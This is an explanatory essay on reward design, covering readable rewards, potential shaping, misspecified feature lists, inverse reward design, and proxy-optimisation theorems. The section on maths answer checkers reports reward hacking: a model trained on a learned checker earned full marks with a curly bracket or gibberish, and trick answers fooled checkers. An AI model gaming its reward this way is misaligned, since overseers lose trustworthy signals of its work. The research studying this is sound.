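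Their success rate rose to 93% when they could also see a score for how closely each reward agreed with the expert, and to 95% when they saw a chart as well. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs of episodes that the reward and the expert rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The driving example has four options: a safe trip, staying parked, a crash, and a one in ten chance of a crash. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that chance agrees with the reward on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

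This is a small study. Muslimani and colleagues also deliberately included rewards that differed in scale or ranked situations short-sightedly, so 65% may understate how well people do on ordinary rewards. Three participants got every choice right from the rewards alone. But the score that helped the others was based on an expert's comparisons of episodes, the same kind of information reward learning uses. A designer who writes a reward by hand to avoid collecting comparisons may still need some to check it.

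The score also helps people write rewards from scratch, but the job is still hard. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants used it to design rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, and still went through 40 iterations.

Another approach is to give designers fewer trade-offs to consider at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and software then inferred a single reward from all of them. This took less time than writing one reward to cover all the environments, and it produced behaviour closer to optimal. The advantage appeared when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, each separate task was as complicated as the joint one, and with only two, the trade-off was easy to see using either method.

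Sanneman and Shah warned that someone could know every weight in a reward and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They proposed testing the two separately, for example by asking people which features matter most and then asking them to demonstrate the best way to do the task. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood rewards with more features less well and found them more tiring to work with. But showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which supports writing rewards down. Grouping features into broader concepts was the next most effective, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

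Measures of the two kinds of knowledge also fall into separate groups. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) used factor analysis, which looks for measures that tend to rise and fall together. She found one group for how well a person's features and weights match a machine's and another for how well their behaviour matches.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied how people respond to a simplified picture of a reward. In one experiment, 51 people saw a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward, displayed with the squares merged into between one and eight regions. They answered a question about the order of importance and drew the best path they could find. The path's score was the position of its total reward between the worst and best possible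 totals. If those were 0 and 10, a path earning 7 would score 0.7.

The less accurate the picture, the worse people did at both judging the order of importance and planning a path. The correlations with the picture's error were −0.83 and −0.97 for the order of importance in the two versions of the grid, but only −0.68 and −0.63 for the path. In a second experiment, where 47 people worked with rewards attached to colours, a more accurate picture still helped them judge importance but had no significant relationship with how well they planned. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the more complicated displays caused this. Path scores may also be noisier. Even so, the results are what one would expect if people can learn what is rewarded without learning how to act on it.

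### Different formulas, same behaviour

A formula can also mislead a reader even when the reward works well. In a corridor with three squares (start, middle and goal), an agent can step forward, or back from the middle to the start. One designer gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Another gives 7 for stepping from the start to the middle, −8.2 for stepping back and −9 for reaching the goal. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, although the second designer seems to want the agent to avoid the goal. The table shows the totals when each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

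| Path | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| One step back on the way | 0.729 | −1.271 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | −2 |

The second total is always exactly 2 lower, so the order never changes. This is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It changes a reward r into

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

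where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount, here 0.9. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, as long as it is zero where an episode ends. In the corridor, it is 2 at the start, 10 in the middle and 0 at the goal, so stepping from the start to the middle earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

The agent gains a square's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. The gain comes one step earlier, but the formula multiplies it by γ, so after discounting the two amounts are equal and cancel. The agent begins on the starting square without arriving there, so no gain cancels the loss when it first leaves. This lowers every total by the starting square's potential, 2, whatever the agent does.

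Muslimani and colleagues prove that the order is guaranteed to stay the same under every choice of potential only if the episodes being compared start in the same way. For example, an agent that begins in the middle and steps to the goal earns 1 under the first reward, more than the 0.9 for going straight there from the start. Under the second reward it earns −9, less than the −1.1 for the episode from the start.

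The bonus for avoiding thirst in the grid world was not potential shaping, because the agent could collect it on every step. With a potential of 0.3 for not being thirsty, the agent would gain reward when it drank and lose it when it became thirsty again, so it would gain nothing by standing at the water.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses potential shaping to make rewards easier to read. Its method searches for the simplest version of a reward that shaping can produce and displays that instead of the original. The paper tries two definitions of a simple reward, one that is close to zero on most steps and one that changes little from one step to the next. The potential is a neural network trained to make the shaped reward as simple as possible. The method only needs the reward's value at individual steps, so it works on both hand-written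 and learned rewards.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. They disguised this reward with shaping, using potentials that were either random or based on the distance to the goal, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated comparisons and demonstrations. In the grid, these rewards remained hard to read. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, they became much simpler but kept some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the method removed shaping successfully when there were no such errors. That would make the simplified rewards useful even when they are noisy.

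They judged readability from the plots and did not test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better. They also point out that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, even though it doesn't change the best policy. A reader could therefore understand the simplified version fully and still be wrong about what a machine trained on the original will do.

Shaping can even make the best behaviour obvious from the formula. In the corridor, a potential of 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle gives a reward of 0 for both forward steps and −0.19 for stepping back, so only the mistake has a nonzero reward. But each potential is the total an agent would collect if it acted perfectly from that square onward, so the designer has to solve the task before she can write the reward this way.

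### Readable models and accuracy

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation added to a black-box model afterwards is a second model, which must differ from the original somewhere, or it would be the original, and is wrong wherever it differs. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern that when a readable model is trained to imitate a policy, people understand only the imitation. They also warn that plausible explanations can increase trust in a machine without showing how it makes decisions.

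Rudin's argument supports choosing a readable reward over a neural reward model with an explanation attached, but it is weaker for rewards than for the decisions she had in mind. When a court uses a readable rule to assess a defendant, the rule itself produces the assessment. Developers use a readable reward to train a policy, which is usually a neural network, so people still have to explain or test it.

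Named terms help a little here. Milani and colleagues describe methods that divide a reward into named parts before training, so that the agent's estimate of what it will gain from each action divides into the same parts. A person can then see, for example, that a car braked because the estimated loss on safety from not braking was larger than the estimated gain on speed. Anderson (2020) tested this kind of display with 124 people watching an agent play a strategy game. Each person saw bars for the parts of the reward, maps highlighting what had influenced the agent, both or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

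Rudin also called it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate. Her most famous example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred pieces of information. She argued that such results are to be expected because, when many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. If this is true of rewards, learned rewards can cover more cases without relying on terms that nobody defined, and one step in the argument for a trade-off fails.

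Rudin's evidence supports the view that a readable reward can be accurate, but gives little reason to expect that a hand-written one will be. An algorithm found the rules for predicting arrests by searching for a short list that fitted the data, whereas a designer who makes up four criteria has not checked them against anything.

Most of the evidence also comes from structured data, such as tables whose columns already have clear meanings. Rudin's claim is mainly about this kind of data, although she also describes readable image classifiers that are nearly as accurate as standard ones. The mug reward has four columns of measurements, so a simple formula might lose no accuracy. A chat assistant's answer is text, and someone has to turn it into columns such as "safe" and "facts" before a simple rule can use it. If a program fills in the columns by matching phrases, anyone can see how it works,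 but a list of fragments about paracetamol gets full marks. A neural network might recognise that the fragments are useless, but nobody could fully explain how it did so.

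## Cases the criteria do not cover

Even if every criterion in a reward is clear, the list may be incomplete. The second step in the argument for a trade-off is that a person can write down only part of what matters. The harm from an omission depends on how a system uses the list.

Criteria can give two cases the same score even when one is better. Suppose a program rewards a maths assistant for reaching the right final answer, and the task is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. One solution divides the top and bottom by 16, and another crosses out the two sixes. Both get 1/4 and earn full marks, although crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether rewarding the second solution is an error depends on what the designer wants. If she cares about valid reasoning, the program has rewarded a bad solution. She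 can add more checks, but *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that passing them all shows only that a solution has none of the faults they test for.

A criterion can also work where its author tested it but measure the wrong thing in a new setting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer whose robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She trains a classifier to recognise the terrain she expects, and the robot behaves well. When the robot later comes across lava, the classifier has no category for it, so the classifier's output is meaningless, and so is any reward calculated from that output.

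If the system learns from feedback, a missing criterion can also distort the weights of the listed ones. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a robot arm that measures its distance from the table but not from people. A woman pushes the arm away from her body. The push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants it lower and carries its load lower for the rest of the trip. With a fixed reward, the robot would have learned nothing from her push. Here it changes the weight on distance from the table, which she had no complaint about, and still doesn't learn to keep away from her.

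### When no weights are right

The robot in that example can learn any reward that is a weighted sum of its features. The set of rewards a system can learn is its hypothesis space, which is misspecified if no reward in it ranks outcomes the way the person does. For example, two paths may be the same distance from the table, but one passes close to the woman. The robot gives both paths the same reward whatever weight it puts on table distance, even though she prefers one of them.

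A hypothesis space can be misspecified even if it includes every relevant feature. For example, a user might want a robot to carry her mug about 20 cm above the table, high enough to clear an apple but low enough that the mug wouldn't smash if it fell. No weight on height makes 20 cm the best option, because a positive weight ranks 30 cm above it, a negative weight ranks 10 cm above it, and a weight of zero ranks all three equally. The designer could replace height with distance from the 20 cm mark, but she would have to know that people want the mug carried at that height.

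Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't help, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two sets of weights, and then a person gives it a push that has a probability of 0.001 under the first set and 0.0001 under the second. Both sets explain the push very poorly, but the robot now assigns the first a probability of 91%, because the update only compares the two sets with each other and doesn't test whether either fits well.

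### Learning less from what does not fit

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier work into a general method for detecting when the robot's list of criteria is incomplete. Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from what the person does. The estimate is high if the person's actions look nearly optimal for some set of weights on the criteria, and low if they look random for every set. The robot treats a low estimate as a sign that something is missing from its list.

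For a push, the estimate depends on wasted effort. The method assumes that people don't push harder than they need to, so it compares the actual push with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of directions a push can have (seven for this arm, one per joint) and λ sets how much people mind the effort. With λ = 1, if a person pushes with size 10 and a push of size 9 would have lowered the cup just as far, she was pushing roughly straight down, and β̂ is 7 / (2 × 19), or about 0.18. If a push of size 3 would have been enough, most of her effort went in some other direction, and β̂ is 7 / (2 × 91), or about 0.04.

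The robot then adjusts its weights by

θ_new = θ_old − α · p · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The last bracket is the change in the features that the push caused, and α is the size of the learning step. The sign is negative because the weights multiply costs, so lower totals are better. The new term, p, is roughly the probability that the listed features explain the push. It depends on β̂ and on how likely the change in features would be with and without a good explanation. Ordinary methods set p to 1, so if a push reduces the height measure by 2 and α is 0.1, they raise the weight on height by 0.2. With p = 0.1, the robot raises it by 0.02.

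To turn β̂ into a probability, the robot needs data on which values are typical. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one named feature of the arm's movement, then calculated β̂ as if the robot had that feature and as if it lacked it. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. The method therefore needs some pushes whose purpose is already known, and Bobu and colleagues could not yet automate this calibration.

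They then tested the full method with 12 participants. The robot arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had or lacked the relevant feature. When it lacked the feature, its final path was significantly closer to the correct one with the new method than with the ordinary one (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less during learning. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference, so caution did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned. They did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a correction doesn't learn what the correction was for.

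The method can also miss the problem. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm by hand past a laptop while keeping the arm away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the person. From one starting position, no weights fitted the demonstrations well, and β was correctly low. From another, several paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. When given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person meant to keep the arm away from the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it used all 12 people's paths together.

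A poor fit doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues' robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path drops straight to the table and then slides along it. But people asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. One demonstration looked like noise, although 12 together were enough to identify the right feature. The researchers say that their method cannot distinguish a bad list of features from a bad model of how people act. Mindermann and Armstrong's result suggests that better statistics alone would not fix this.

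According to Bobu and colleagues, the biggest limitation is that a richer hypothesis space makes omissions harder to detect. When the robot has only three features, a push that they don't explain stands out. If it uses a neural network instead, some reward will often fit the push, and the robot needs much more varied data to rule out every wrong explanation. A learned reward may have fewer gaps than a short list of features, but Bobu and colleagues stress that any model can lack something a person cares about.

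These experiments used a few features and simple movements. Later work did more than ignore corrections, for instance by letting people teach the robot the missing feature. Merker and colleagues developed a method for asking about neglected features, but they still assume that those features are on the list.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Bobu and colleagues look for omissions by watching people, whereas a robot using inverse reward design looks for them in the written reward. If Alice tested her reward only on maps without lava, the missing lava penalty is not evidence of whether she minds lava. The robot therefore considers which true rewards would make the behaviour that the written reward produces good in the settings she had in mind.

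Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values on the training map. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her true weights are w, given the written weights w̃, is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward. φ̃ lists the features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map, such as how many squares of grass the robot crosses. β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she might have written, so the probability of w depends on how well w̃ does compared with the alternatives.

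Suppose the training map has two routes, one over 10 squares of dirt and one over 6 squares of grass. Half the rewards Alice might write lead to the dirt route, and half lead to the grass route. She writes one that leads to the dirt route. The table shows how likely she was to write such a reward under three possible true rewards, with β = 5.

| True reward per square (dirt, grass, lava) | Total for dirt route | Total for grass route | Probability of a reward that leads to dirt |
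|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.3, −10 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.98 |
| −0.1, −0.3, +10 | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.98 |
| −0.1, −0.1, −10 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

If the three were equally likely to begin with, the written reward makes the last one about one-eighth as likely as either of the others. The first two remain equally likely, because neither route crosses lava. This would be true whatever number Alice had written for lava.

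The robot still has to choose a path without knowing what lava is worth. On a new map, it can take a short cut over four squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over 12 squares of dirt. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value is zero, so the short cut scores −0.4 on average and the detour −1.2. A robot that maximises the average score drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot risk-averse by having it draw several sets of weights from the distribution and choose the path whose worst score is best. The short cut's worst score is −10.4, so the robot takes the detour.

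When a robot plans for the worst case, its choices depend on which behaviour is scored as zero. If a designer measures every score relative to one action, that action scores zero under every set of weights, and the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features of behaviour on the training map. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because a single sampled set of weights then had to give a low score to only one type of terrain, not all of them at once.

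"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but 5% of the test map was lava. In the easiest version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, and the experimenters picked the written reward at random. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally could drive through it.

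In another version, two sensors identified the terrain. They always agreed in training, so Alice could have based her reward on either. On the test map, one sensor mistook lava for grass and the other mistook it for the target. A robot that relies on the second sensor heads for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot gives equal probability to rewards based on either sensor, since they would have produced the same behaviour in training. A cautious robot then goes to a square that both sensors identify as the target.

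The hardest version had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. In one condition, the experimenters fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still largely avoided lava, because many rewards that gave the same scores to the familiar terrain gave different scores to lava, some of them very low. In the other condition, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only the labels. Every method did much worse, because on a map with several lava squares there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one of them as the target.

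A designer would find the labels easier to read, because "target is worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2" makes sense on its own, unlike 50 weights on unnamed numbers. But sorting every square into three named categories throws away most of the evidence that a square belongs to none of them. This partly supports the idea of a trade-off between readability and generalisation, although a designer could presumably add a fourth label for terrain that the classifier doesn't recognise.

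The method has serious limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The robot also needs to know which settings Alice, the designer, had in mind. Calculating the distribution means solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks. The experiments simulated Alice, so they don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. The hypothesis space also has to contain the true reward or something close to it. If the robot described each terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants.

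### A separate reward for each setting

The software in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, which followed in 2018, used the same formula to combine people's separate rewards. Writing them separately helps because a change to a shared reward that fixes one setting often breaks another. The software treats each reward as independent evidence about a single true reward θ and multiplies the probabilities:

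P(θ | all written rewards) ∝ P(θ) · P(θ̃₁ | θ, setting 1) · P(θ̃₂ | θ, setting 2) · …

For example, a designer chooses one reward for a room with a vase and another for a room with a person. The first reward shows how long a detour she would accept to protect the vase, and the second shows how long a detour she would accept to give the person space. Together, they show how much a near miss with the vase matters compared with one with the person, though she never had to consider both at once.

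In the main experiments, 30 people designed rewards for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each setting took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. In settings the participants had not seen, the loss in value relative to the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller with the reward inferred from the separate ones. Some of that advantage could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, but separate rewards still did better when the experimenters also applied the inference to the rewards written for all settings at once.

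Participants adjusted sliders for features that the experimenters had chosen, so no feature could be missing. They could also see the path they were trying to produce, so they didn't have to work out what good behaviour looked like. The results therefore show that dividing the work helps people find weights, which matters for coverage because a wrong weight can misrank a case as badly as a missing feature can. They don't show that it helps people notice missing features, although thinking about one room at a time might well do that.

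*Expectation Alignment* (2024) later criticised this line of research for never defining what makes a written reward wrong. It calls a reward misspecified if the behaviour an agent derives from it does not meet the user's expectations. By this definition, an incomplete list is fine as long as the omission never affects what the agent does, so Alice's first reward was adequate until there was lava.

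### Programs that check maths answers

In the robot studies, the experimenters chose what to leave out, so the results show what an omission does but not how common omissions are. Programs that check maths answers are a better test of how common they are. Developers often train language models on problems with known answers, and hand-written code compares the model's final answer with the reference. The aim is narrow, people agree on what counts as correct, and programmers have tried hard to write complete rules.

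*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators. More than 99% of the answers a checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

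The rejected answers were usually in a form that the rules did not cover. A checker may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or 0.5π with 90°. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several checkers and warns that even the one its developers used extensively can fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

If a designer forgets a way of writing the right answer, these rules reject good answers, whereas an omission from a list of faults lets bad answers through. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four are correct, but the checker doesn't recognise the form of one correct answer. The average reward is 3/8, so that answer gets an advantage of −0.375 when it should get +0.5, and training makes correct reasoning less likely.

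Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A model could partly solve this problem by learning to write answers in the form that the checker accepts, but training with a coded checker alone still gave worse results than training with a hybrid. In the hybrid, a small language model rechecks answers that the code rejects. A model with seven billion parameters averaged 55.0% on six maths benchmarks after training with the code alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, which took about a quarter more training time. On general science the gap was 3.6 points. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the hybrid was also ahead on a second maths dataset.

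Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to check answers. Among answers that the code had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was a much worse source of reward. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained on this reward had learned to get full marks with a single curly bracket or a long string of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6%, hardly better than with the code alone, and its performance later collapsed.

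This is reward hacking, where a system raises its reward while the outcome the designer wants gets worse. The coded checker was less accurate on ordinary answers, but the model in training did not find a way to exploit it. A reward's accuracy on typical answers therefore matters less than how it scores the strange answers the model finds during training. A rigid rule has an advantage on those answers, because no equivalence rule would accept a curly bracket as a match for "3 hours".

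However, some learned checkers are hard to exploit. Huang and colleagues tested a range of checkers with 13 kinds of trick answer. Those that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often easy to fool, including the small model that had worked well in the hybrid. Stray symbols alone fooled that model 24% of the time, and they suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover this trick. But the main kinds of trick fooled a checker trained to give only a verdict about 1% of the time or less. When they used this checker for training, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout.

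Later work mostly supports keeping the hand-written code that checks answers and adding to it where it fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has a small language model review rejected answers, then uses the reviews to estimate how often the code is wrong and correct the training signal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker becomes very important when answers are harder to verify.

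Another option is to find out which forms the rules miss. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that an overall error rate doesn't show where the errors are. It takes an answer known to be correct, rewrites it in a way that cannot change its meaning, and tests whether the checker still accepts it. Rewrites that change the meaning reveal wrong answers that the checker accepts. Developers can then add the missing rules and still read the whole program. But someone has to think of the rewrites, so an unusual form that nobody thought of when writing the rules may also be missing from the tests.

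## What optimisation does to an incomplete list

People mostly test a reward on cases they have thought of, but training pushes a system towards whatever scores highest, including cases nobody considered. A reward that ranks almost every ordinary case correctly can still give its highest score to a terrible case.

Suppose a program divides a city's budget of 10 units between roads (x₁) and water pipes (x₂). The city can also sell existing pipes to pay for more roads, which makes x₂ negative. The true value of a budget is −exp(−x₁) − exp(−x₂), so each unit cut from roads or pipes does more harm than the last. The designer forgot about pipes, so her reward is only −exp(−x₁). This reward is a proxy, which means the system optimises it in place of what the designer wants.

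| Roads | Pipes | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.135 | −0.136 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.0067 | −0.0135 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.00005 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −0.0000003 | −148 |

Between 2 and 5 units of roads, the proxy and the true value rise together. If the designer tests only budgets in that range, her reward will rank every pair correctly. But the program continues past 5, and going from (5, 5) to (15, −5) raises the proxy by less than 0.01 while lowering the true value by about 148.

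The errors can be much rarer than this. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. A proxy could copy the other three ratings but give the collision a 1, and an agent maximising this proxy would crash the trains. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings, and one wrong rating among them could still cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no setting as perfect, a proxy this bad exists whenever the designer's test lets through even one wrong rating. They don't show that training is likely to produce one, and in a related model they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be fine.

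The railway example suggests changing the search as well as the reward. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring options. If it picked from the top 1% of a million settings, it would choose the collision about once in 10,000 tries, while a maximiser would choose it every time. But it would usually miss the best option too.

### When a missing criterion must do harm

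Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions every incomplete proxy eventually leads to a loss. Their model makes five assumptions:

1. A list of attributes, such as roads and pipes, describes the world, and the true value rises with each of them.
2. Attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls.
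3. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
4. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
5. The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or raises it without limit.

They assume nothing else about how the machine works. If it settles in one state, every attribute missing from the list must be at its minimum. If there were any pipes left to sell, selling them would pay for more roads and raise the proxy. This may be harmless if the minimum is high, as it would be in a city with a law against selling pipes.

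Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need one more condition to guarantee harm. For every level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds, optimisation pushes the true value below any given level, as long as a missing attribute's minimum is low enough. If it fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy without this happening.

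The proof uses a budget at the edge of what is acceptable. Suppose the city will accept any budget worth at least −1. Of these, the one with the most roads is about (10, 0). Selling a little more pipe would still pay for more road, so the budget with the highest proxy score must be one the city would reject. The true value of the program's final budget depends on how far x₂ can fall. It is about −1 if the lower limit is 0, −148 if the limit is −5, and about −22,000 if the limit is −10.

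The budget meets the condition because each extra unit of road or pipe is worth less than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true value from a slight increase in that attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. Here, sensitivity is exp(−x). At (5, 5), roads and pipes are equally sensitive. At (15, −5), a little more pipe is worth nearly 500 million times as much as the same amount of road, but the proxy still includes only road.

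### Where the assumptions may not hold

Returns don't always diminish. If the true value were x₁ + x₂, moving from (5, 5) to (15, −5) would leave it at 10, because an extra unit of road would always make up for a lost unit of pipe.

The criteria left off the list may also not fall far enough to cause a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to 0, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited in this example because a negative value uses up as much of the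 100 as a positive value of the same size, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero.

Some missing attributes also don't compete with the listed ones. A chat assistant, for example, can learn to state more correct facts without becoming ruder. In addition, no real system optimises its proxy forever. The theorem covers the eventual result of optimisation but doesn't establish how much is too much, which a developer who can stop training at any time needs to know.

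The theorem also covers only proxies that leave something out. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth considers the model insightful but wants it to include proxies that depend on every attribute in a simpler way than the true value does. Cross and colleagues study such proxies and find that including every attribute is not enough. If the feasible states are bounded, then for each state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute but leads to that state, however little people value it. Their example is a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

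A small error in the weights can produce this in the city. Suppose the designer remembers the pipes and writes 1.01x₁ + x₂. The weights differ by only 1%, which is nearly right at (5, 5), where roads and pipes matter equally. But every unit moved from pipes to roads gains 0.01 points, so with a floor of −5 the program again ends at (15, −5). Sorting budgets by roads and then by pipes gives the same result. In both cases the list is complete, and the fault is in how the criteria are combined.

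### Keeping the search in check

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy leaves out. If the city is at (2, 5) with 3 units unspent and the program has to leave pipes at 5, the city can only move to (5, 5), and every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the machine has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

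The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. This guarantees nothing if the machine is wasteful, because it could destroy many pipes to build an inch of road before anyone stepped in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine reduces a missing attribute only as much as it must to raise a listed one. They prove that if the proxy lists the attributes that are currently most sensitive, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. Starting from (2, 8), the designer would list roads and stop the machine at (5, 5), where pipes become just as sensitive.

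Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the machine leaves unlisted attributes alone and the person lists the most and least sensitive attributes at each update, the world approaches the best feasible state, provided that the true value and the constraint are suitably smooth and curved. But the person has to know how much every attribute matters at each point, including the ones she leaves out, so this helps a designer who can list only a few criteria at a time but not one who has never thought of an attribute such as the pipes.

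### Which terms can a designer drop?

Designers sometimes leave terms out on purpose to keep a reward simple. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of when this is safe. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the average total reward under one function while lowering it under the other. One function may still rate two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

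"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and a policy is a choice of rooms to clean.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
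| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Roughly, a designer can omit details if together they matter no more than any single thing she keeps. This is hard to achieve with a short list of criteria, because many small omissions can together outweigh an item on it.

Even the first row stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both rewards. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it scores 1.4 on the true reward but only 0.4 on the proxy, which ranks it below the worse policy.

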